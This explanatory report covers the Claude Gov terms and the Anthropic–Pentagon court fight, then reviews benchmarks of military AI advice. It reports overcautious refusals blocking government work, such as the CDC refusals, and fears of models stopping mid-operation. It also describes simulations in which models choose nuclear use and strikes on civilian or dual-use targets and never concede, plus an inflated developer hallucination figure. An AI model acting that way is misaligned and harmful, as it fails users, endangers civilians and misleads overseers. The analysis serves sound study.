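
### Claude Gov

Anthropic's government terms are the best documented because the company sued the Pentagon. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin describes Claude Gov in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026). The government did not dispute the facts below.

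| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervenes | Gives prompts a risk score that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | The public policy | Fewer restrictions, agreed with the Pentagon's platform partners |
| Intelligence and cyber work | Restricted | Allows foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection |
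| Remaining bans for the Pentagon | The public policy's full list | Lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |

Anthropic could not enforce the two bans by technical means. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and once it had delivered a model it could not access, change or shut it down. A deployed model stays the same until somebody replaces it, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test the new model first. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to monitor millions of Americans, a high risk score might have appeared on a government system, but Anthropic would have learned of it only if someone told the company.

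Of the ways companies enforce their public policies, only the model's training could still have some effect. Claude Gov apparently refused less than the public product. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Lin attributes those refusals to the CDC not having the model tailored for government.

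Claude Gov also seems to have met most of Trump's June standard months before he set it. A company can't disable a deployed model that it has no way to access. The supplier was left with a promise by the customer, which it could enforce only by finding out about a violation and then ending the contract or going to court.

### What the two bans leave out

Neither of Anthropic's bans covers advice on targets that a person then approves. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gives an example of fully autonomous use in which Claude "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", determines that the conditions for an attack are met, and launches the weapon. If an officer approves the strike before the launch, the use doesn't fit this example, even if Claude did everything else.

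The table compares how the clause and the bans would apply to five tasks. The answers are based on a plain reading of the terms, and a court could disagree about the last two.

| Task | "Any lawful use" clause | Claude Gov's two bans |
|---|---|---|
| Translating an intercepted foreign phone call | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ranking radar sites for a commander | Allowed | Allowed |
| Recommending a target that an officer approves in ten seconds | Allowed if the attackers still meet their legal duties | Allowed, unless such a quick approval doesn't count as human control |
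| Running a drone that selects and attacks targets by itself | Allowed where the law permits it | Banned |
| Searching commercially available records on millions of Americans | Allowed unless a law forbids it | Probably banned |

The Pentagon read Anthropic's terms as allowing use in combat. In a March 2 memorandum, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations, a use he called "clearly permitted" under the existing terms. He later explained that an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor. Lin found no record of whether the executive was worried about the model's ability, the law or the morality of the operation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

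The D.C. Circuit majority instead describes the episode as a dispute over whether the contract prohibited using Claude in an overseas operation. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's own words. His memorandum and Amodei's reply suggest that both sides thought the terms allowed the use, although the comment may still have made officials doubt that the terms would continue to allow it.

Claude's reported work inside Maven during the Iran war therefore probably did not violate Anthropic's terms, as long as people approved the strikes.

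### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

#### Negotiations and the February deadline

Talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil began in the fall of 2025. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to drop all usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Until then, the Pentagon had treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier, clearing it for top secret work after 18 months of vetting and awarding it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

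From December 4, Michael and Amodei traded emails and draft contract language, and according to Lin the exchanges were consistently respectful. The argument also became public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers reported on the talks. In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He also said it did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about who had the right to rule these uses out.

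Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential.

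Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations but could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

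#### Designations under two laws

A supply chain risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier from certain technology purchases. Hegseth used two statutes that define the risk slightly differently. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in response to worries about attacks on military systems through the global technology industry. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of a 2018 law and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product. An American company that openly negotiates a contract fits the second definition more easily than the first, but it fits neither well.

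Michael was still negotiating on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation. He emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's March 2 memorandum, which called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Anthropic (2026) notes in its appeal brief that it did not receive the full determination under § 4713 until March 19.

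Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the 2018 law sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

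#### The two rulings

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. The D.C. Circuit considered much of the same history and ruled for the Pentagon, two to one, on September 25.

| Question | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | § 3252 | § 4713 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, and the designation was arbitrary | The Pentagon had ample support for thinking so |
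| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, the Pentagon notified it promptly and let it contest the decision |
| What else did the court decide? | The bans on federal use and on contractors' business were also unlawful | The case covered only exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |

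The two courts disagreed about speech, but both argued from timing. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. He reasoned that the campaigning could not explain the designation, because the Pentagon had not punished the company for it in 2024 or 2025. Lin reasoned that Anthropic's usage restrictions could not explain the designation either, because they had been in place for two years without any complaint about security.

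Two things were new in February: Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's clause and the public quarrel about it. Amodei's statement of February 26 contained both, so the timing alone can't show which one mattered. Michael's memorandum is better evidence. In it, he cites the contract terms as one reason the risk had grown, and he also complains about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic would probably have lost its Pentagon work over the refusal alone, but the ban on contractors' unrelated business is much harder to explain without the quarrel.

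The courts also disagreed about the technology. Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Lin found no evidence of a way to do so, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The D.C. Circuit relied on restrictions inside the model, which it said had more than once stopped Claude from performing government tasks. The documented example in Lin's order is Claude's refusals at the CDC, which came from a commercial version.

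Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She concluded that the law did not authorize the Pentagon's action, so she did not need to decide the free speech question. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, Henderson thought Congress was concerned with hostile states, not with a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes instead that she thought Anthropic met the law's definition of a risk. This appears to be a mistake, since that view would have supported the majority.

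#### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading and argues that Congress's words show it had other threats in mind.

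The request was still pending in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would likely agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and the court could rehear the case without reversing the ruling.

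For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling blocks the broader bans unless a higher court overturns it. If Anthropic won, the Pentagon would still not have to buy Claude, since Lin stressed that the department can choose any supplier. Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic's models.

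### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon defends the clause by arguing that elected officials should decide how the military uses lawful tools, that a supplier's limits could make those tools fail in combat, and that the law already rules out the uses people fear most. It therefore concludes that it should not buy models with any limits beyond those set by law.

#### Elected officials should choose among lawful uses

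One argument against letting AI companies restrict military use is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. In his February 27 post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race*, compares the company to an aircraft maker that sells the military a fighter jet with a list of things the jet may not bomb.

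The fear of a veto has some basis in the negotiations. Michael stated in court papers that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. A commander would understandably object to that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but requiring the Pentagon to call for exceptions would still give the company some say over individual missions.

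The best objection is that refusing to sell something is not a veto, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position but accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. The premise therefore supports dropping Anthropic as a supplier much more than it supports calling the company a security risk or stopping a defense contractor from using Claude for its payroll.

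The comparison with the fighter jet also leaves out the safety limits that aircraft makers commonly give pilots, such as how fast and how heavily loaded a plane can safely fly. Anthropic presented its ban on autonomous warfare partly as this kind of warning. Its ban on surveillance depends more on values, so it is closer to the list of targets that a buyer may not bomb.

#### A supplier's limits could fail forces in combat

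The D.C. Circuit majority found this premise persuasive. It described a "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model would remain "unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A refusal could lead to deaths, for example if troops under fire need a translation and the model declines because the text describes violence.

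But an "any lawful use" clause does not prevent such a refusal, because the refusal comes from the model's training, which the clause does not change. All the major companies train their assistants to refuse some requests. In the Vals AI tests of public models, GPT-6 Astra marked targets far less often than Claude Sonnet 5.5 when the researchers gave no pretext. Government versions may behave differently, but on that evidence a military customer would have had more trouble with unexpected refusals from OpenAI's model than from Anthropic's.

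The Pentagon would get more protection from testing each model on realistic military requests before relying on it, and from keeping a second model available. The government's lawyers replied that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behavior before delivery to reflect its own moral judgments. Testing might miss a hidden behavior that rarely appears. But any supplier could make such a change, and signing the clause would not stop a company willing to deceive its customer.

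#### The law already rules out the worst uses

Parnell's statement that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal implies that Anthropic was asking for a ban the Pentagon did not need. On this view, repeating the law in a contract only gives the company a chance to interpret it.

The premise is weaker for autonomous weapons, which US policy allows under a directive that the secretary can change. For surveillance, much depends on what counts as "mass surveillance" and on which data the government can lawfully obtain. The premise can also be an argument against the Pentagon's position, because if the department never intends to do either thing, accepting the bans would have little downside beyond the risk of disputes about borderline cases.

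### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case also has three premises: that the maker of a model knows where it is unreliable, that existing law did not anticipate some of what AI makes possible, and that the Pentagon can use another supplier if it dislikes the terms. The company concludes that it may keep two narrow bans.

#### The maker knows where its model is unreliable

Anthropic, which had trained and tested Claude, did not believe the model could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. In a January 15 email, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running its own operations.

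This is plausible for general weaknesses, such as a tendency to make up facts. Anthropic knows much less about how Claude performs on military work, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. A targeting officer who has checked a thousand of Claude's answers against classified records may understand its failures at that task better than anyone at the company. The Pentagon also runs its own evaluations before it deploys a model.

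Even if the maker knows best, it could warn the customer and leave the decision to them. Anthropic would presumably reply that some mistakes are too serious for a warning to be enough, especially when the customer has announced that speed matters more than imperfect alignment. That makes sense for a weapon that fires without anyone checking. It also means that the ban should end once the model is reliable enough, so a fair contract would specify what evidence of reliability would be enough to end it.

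#### Existing law did not foresee these uses

Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance of Americans that current law does not address. If an agency can lawfully obtain address records, photographs and location data on a whole city, an assistant removes most of the labor that once kept the agency from building a profile of each resident. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

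Critics can still object that Congress, not suppliers, should fill gaps in the law. If each supplier fills them in its own way, the limits on government surveillance will depend on which company won the latest contract. Those limits can also disappear when the Pentagon changes suppliers, as it has now done for much of its classified work. These are serious objections to relying on contracts permanently, but they are less convincing as reasons for a company to leave the gaps open in the meantime, since Congress can take years to act and may not act at all.

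#### The Pentagon can buy from someone else

Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from". If that is true, two bans in one company's contract do not prevent the military from doing anything.

Switching takes time, though. Trump's phase-out allowed six months, and the Pentagon still had about a tenth of its classified AI work left to move in September. A commander who discovers during a war that a model's terms forbid something cannot replace the model immediately. The argument that the bans leave the Pentagon free to choose would also fail if every leading company kept the same bans, because the military would then have no comparable alternative. Some of Anthropic's supporters might welcome that outcome, but they could not then make this argument.

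The dispute may make such joint resistance less likely. CCIA, a tech industry association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. A smaller AI company that asks for a limit in its contract could now lose more than the sale.

### Advice on targets under either position

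Under either side's preferred contract, the officer could ask for a ranking of radar sites, and no one would have to test the answer. The Pentagon would allow the request because it is lawful, and Anthropic because a person makes the final decision. Dorsey's criticism that the companies' red lines draw attention away from tools for selecting targets therefore applies to the whole dispute, including Anthropic's part.

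This is more awkward for Anthropic because its argument about reliability should also apply to advice. If a model is too unreliable to choose a target alone, its recommendations may also be wrong too often for a hurried officer to catch. Anthropic can answer that a human check makes enough difference to justify separate rules. That may be true when the officer has an hour and the original reports, but it is less likely when she has ten seconds and a one-line explanation. The two bans would treat both cases as human decisions.

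A contract could allow targeting advice and attach conditions to it. This would be better than banning all such advice, which would also stop an assistant from pointing out that a target file is seven years old. The Pentagon could agree to list the targeting tasks for which it has tested a model, keep the model's answer with the target file, and send the company a declassified description of serious errors. The company would then learn of military failures that it now doesn't know about, but it would gain no say over any particular strike. None of these conditions would prohibit a lawful use, although the Pentagon might still reject them as constraints under Hegseth's memorandum.

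## How reliable the advice is

A contract can allow an officer to ask an assistant to rank radar sites even if nobody has checked how good such rankings are. The advice can get a fact wrong, such as whether a radar is still in place, misjudge what the law of armed conflict permits, or recommend force where a milder option would be enough. Researchers have tested general-purpose models for all three failures, mostly in settings very unlike a real headquarters.

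### Factual errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. Each question has one short, exact answer. For the heating value of coal coke, for example, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is wrong.

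The model sees no documents and cannot search the web. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. A second model then sorts the responses into correct, partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). The hallucination rate is

*i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*).

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 25 percent, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 40 questions it didn't get right, although only 10 percent of its responses are false. The table shows rates from the autumn of 2026.

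| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

The two rates of 4 percent come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version of the test. The rate for GPT-6 Astra comes from the company's September 2026 review, which gives 92 percent as the rate before that model. The other rates come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Artificial Analysis revised the question set in October, so the September figure is not strictly comparable with later ones.

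A model with little knowledge can still have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy, 79 percent, and the best net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answers about 12 percent of questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is about 12 ÷ 21, or 57 percent, which means that when it does not have the right answer, it guesses more than half the time.

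The best kind of model for the officer depends on what she can look up elsewhere. If her unit has a current list of radar sightings, an assistant that often declines to answer would delay her by a few minutes, while a confident wrong answer could do much more harm.

Developers' own figures can be very different. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's launch post first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, and the company then changed the number. A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and setup. That variation is too small to explain the gap between 4.2 and 51 percent, so the two companies were presumably measuring different things. A buyer who sees a hallucination rate in a sales document needs to ask what the denominator is.

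These rates don't predict how often the officer's ranking will be wrong. Jackson and colleagues say their questions are not "trivia style", because they cover professional fields, but the test still requires a model to recall short, difficult facts. The officer's assistant works from forty reports, so it is more likely to leave out a date, merge two sites or rely on an old sighting over a newer one. A test without documents cannot detect those errors. The chatbot that misjudged the Chinese ship's cargo, for example, did so even though it had both the manifest and secret intercepts.

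Other differences make it hard to predict whether the test overstates or understates an assistant's reliability in practice. Models are instructed to stay silent when unsure on the test, but an officer who asks for eight sites may get eight even if the reports support only five. That could make guessing more common in her office. However, the test's designers chose questions that leading models find hard, so an assistant may lack the knowledge it needs less often in ordinary work. Every test question also has one settled answer, while intelligence reports contradict each other and an enemy may have planted some of them.

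The highest and lowest rates in the table are probably somewhat informative. A model with a rate of 4 percent seems more likely than one with 59 percent to write that a report gives no date for a sighting. Anyone with a few dozen old reports could check this by deleting the dates and asking each model when somebody last saw the radar.

### Legal questions

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know the rules that bind US forces. The researchers took clauses from the Law of War, the Rules of Engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation, which covers the professional conduct of Defense Department personnel. They had Claude, GPT and Gemini models turn the clauses into multiple-choice questions with three options each, checked the questions by hand, and kept 519. They then tested 21 models on these questions without giving them extra documents or examples.

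The paper lists accuracy for 20 of the models, from 81.1 to 95.4 percent. Random guessing would score about 33 percent.

| Model | Accuracy | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 95.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.4% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 93.1% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 82.4% | 1.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.1% | 0% |

These models are old or small by late 2026 standards, and current ones would probably do better. Refusals were rare, with the highest rate at 1.7 percent (nine of 519 questions). The researchers had removed violent wording to avoid setting off safety filters, which may explain why they found so few refusals when FitzGerald and colleagues report many. Ordinary military terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" still seemed to trigger some refusals.

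A high score is limited evidence of reliable advice, because the questions mostly test whether a model can recognize a rule. In one example, destroying a target would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct option restates the proportionality rule, while one of the wrong options is that the law never protects civilians killed incidentally. A careful reader with no legal training could pick the right answer. Another sample question, about a general's financial disclosure form, is unrelated to targeting.

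The officer needs a different kind of help with the communications post above the clinic. Any good model can state that civilian harm must not be excessive, but someone still has to estimate how many people are in the building, decide how much the post matters, and weigh one against the other. The ARMOR results suggest that models are weaker at this kind of judgment. They did best at identifying facts in the scenario, such as signs of hostile intent, and worse at resolving ambiguity or applying proportionality under uncertainty. Even strong models scored lower on questions about moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees.

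Johns and colleagues conclude that using general-purpose models for military decision support without further controls is premature. That conclusion is reasonable, but the benchmark supports it mainly because it omits deception, live sensor data and long plans. A score of 95 percent shows that a model can usually recognize the rule, which is little help to a military lawyer who can look it up herself.

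### Target choices in simulated conflicts

A model that recognizes a rule in a quiz may not follow it when trying to win a war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested this by having models run countries in a simulated air conflict. Each simulation had six invented countries, all run by copies of the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, a country chose three actions from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomatic messages to airstrikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models, ten in each of three regions.

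Half of the 30 actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets. Dual-use objects, such as power stations and railway stations, have both civilian and military functions. The term is not a legal category. Such an object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage, and the attack must still satisfy the rules on proportionality and precaution.

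- **Civilian target rate:** the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation. If *C*ᵣ is the number of such strikes in simulation *r* and there are *R* simulations, the rate is (*C*₁ + … + *C*ᵣ + … + *C*_R) ÷ *R*.
- **Dual-use target rate:** the same average for strikes on dual-use targets.

Despite their names, both rates are counts, not percentages. Drinkall also assigned each type of civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three historical attacks of that type. For example, a strike on a bridge counts as 5 deaths and one on a hospital as 210.

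| Model | Civilian target rate | Simulations with a civilian strike | Dual-use target rate | Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

The last two columns cover only civilian and dual-use strikes. For all three models, expected deaths per strike were higher at the end of the simulations than at the beginning. Civilian target rates differ significantly only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and dual-use rates do not differ significantly between any two models.

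In each simulation, six countries take three actions on each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 choices. Picking at random from the list would produce about 42 civilian strikes and 42 dual-use strikes. Compared with chance, the models avoided civilian targets strongly but not completely, and avoided dual-use targets much less.

The dual-use result may matter more in practice. Nearly any officer would balk at a recommendation to bomb a refugee camp. But bombing a power station can be lawful and looks routine, so an officer may not ask whether a hospital depends on it.

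Drinkall warns that the list of actions may have encouraged aggression because half of them are strikes. The three models are also outdated, the death estimates are rough, and no human players faced the same choices. The study's strongest evidence is that models differ under identical conditions, so the choice of supplier may affect how much risk the advice poses to civilians.

### Nuclear crisis games

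The most alarming figures about escalation come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players took the roles of leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total.

Each turn, the model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received them as verbal descriptions without numbers. The software sometimes randomly replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

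At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
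| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule pushed a less extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks also worked badly as deterrents, since opponents backed down after only 25 percent of them.

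GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. It also lost every open-ended game but won 75 percent of those with a deadline. Payne notes that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways, so he cannot fully isolate the effect of time. Still, military users' requests often include a deadline, and a model that seems cautious in tests without one might advise them differently.

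#### A benchmark with fewer nuclear strikes

Another study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It used 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

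Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to, because one study counts games and the other counts single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions for the two sides combined. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike per game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 percent. Repetition could explain a good part of the difference. The rest may come from the games' opponents, deadlines and rules for winning, or from the studies' use of different models.

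Jensen and colleagues also found that the advice was unstable. All five runs of the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time, with rates ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of the questions, the same model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. A commander who asks only once cannot tell from the answer that another run might contradict it. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

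The advice also varied with the country the model was advising. Across models, nuclear threats or use made up 31 percent of the answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, so the researchers do not call it bias. Some models also recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

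Earlier war games are now mostly of historical interest because the models they tested are long out of date. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated conflicts between invented countries, in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. Newer results suggest that the problem did not disappear as models improved, but the newer studies use different games, so comparing them with the earlier ones can't establish a trend.

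### What invented wars can and cannot show

A war game can show that a model is capable of giving a certain kind of advice. If a model recommends a nuclear strike in a fictional crisis, a buyer can no longer assume that its training prevents such advice. Researchers can also use games to compare models under the same conditions and to find which details of a prompt change the answer.

Simulated war games cannot show how often the same advice would appear in a real headquarters. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial. They had fictional states, simplified forces and clear winners, and some prompts included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. The most likely continuation of a text about two nuclear rivals racing to win a contest may well be an attack. Nothing in the game corresponds to a city full of people. Human players also know that nobody will die, but they can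 bring a fear of nuclear war acquired outside the game.

The largest omission is that none of the studies by Payne, Drinkall, and Jensen and colleagues had people make the same decisions for comparison. It is therefore unclear whether the 95 percent rate of nuclear use in Payne's game would be high for human players, although it is high compared with the real world, where no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

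The models in Payne's and Drinkall's games also had a different role from the officer's assistant. They acted as governments, whereas the assistant writes a paragraph that she can reject. A tendency to escalate could still mildly affect the ranking it gives her, for instance by placing sites to bomb above sites to jam or watch. Neither study tested this, but a researcher could easily do so by giving the model the same reports, asking for ways to reduce the threat from the air defenses, and counting how many of the options involve explosive weapons.

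### The case that assistants protect civilians

All of these tests measure the model's faults, but a fair judgment also requires a comparison with what would happen without it. An officer with two hours to read forty reports may skim most of them and miss the mention of a clinic in the thirty-eighth. An assistant that reads every report could catch it and save the people inside, even if it makes mistakes elsewhere. *Why the Military Can't Trust AI*, a critical essay in Foreign Affairs, acknowledges research on how generative AI might help forces distinguish civilians from military targets.

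Assistants could be especially useful for checking whether civilians are present, because much of the relevant evidence is public and tedious to go through. School websites, clinic hours, maps and local news can contradict an old target file. Such a check might have found the school at Minab. Wrongly flagging a barracks as a possible school is a relatively harmless error, because an analyst only loses some time looking at it.

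The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps forces limit harm to civilians, developed a "civilian environment layer" for the Maven Smart System and an assistant called AskSage. According to Dorsey and her co-author Sarah Shoker, the Pentagon claimed in an annual report to Congress that these reduced the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 percent during an Army exercise.

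If that figure is right, a ten-hour check would take 18 minutes, and staff could check about 33 sites in the time they now need for one. This could greatly improve protection. It might also raise the legal standard, because a force that can check a building in minutes has a weaker excuse for not checking. Shoker and Dorsey argue that when technology makes more precautions feasible, the law can require more of them.

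Nobody has independently verified the 97 percent time saving, and it doesn't measure accuracy. An assistant could save time by approving every site without looking at it. The figure also comes from a single exercise, and an assistant that works well in a place with good maps and many local websites could fail in one without them. It also matters whether commanders use the saved hours for more checks or more strikes.

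Staff cuts make the claim harder to rely on. The center shrank from roughly 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. An assistant can help each of the nine work faster, but someone still has to decide which sites need attention and object when a file looks wrong.

#### Civilian deaths in Iran

Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran during the first 40 days of the 2026 war. Shoker and Dorsey cite this count in answer to supporters of AI in targeting, who often argue that better intelligence leads to more precise strikes and fewer civilian deaths.

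The count is strong evidence against the claim that AI made this a war with few civilian victims, but weak evidence about whether AI increased or reduced civilian deaths. Israel was also bombing Iran, so the US campaign, which used Maven, did not cause all the deaths. The total also doesn't show how many deaths resulted from bad recommendations rather than old databases, large bombs or decisions to accept the risk.

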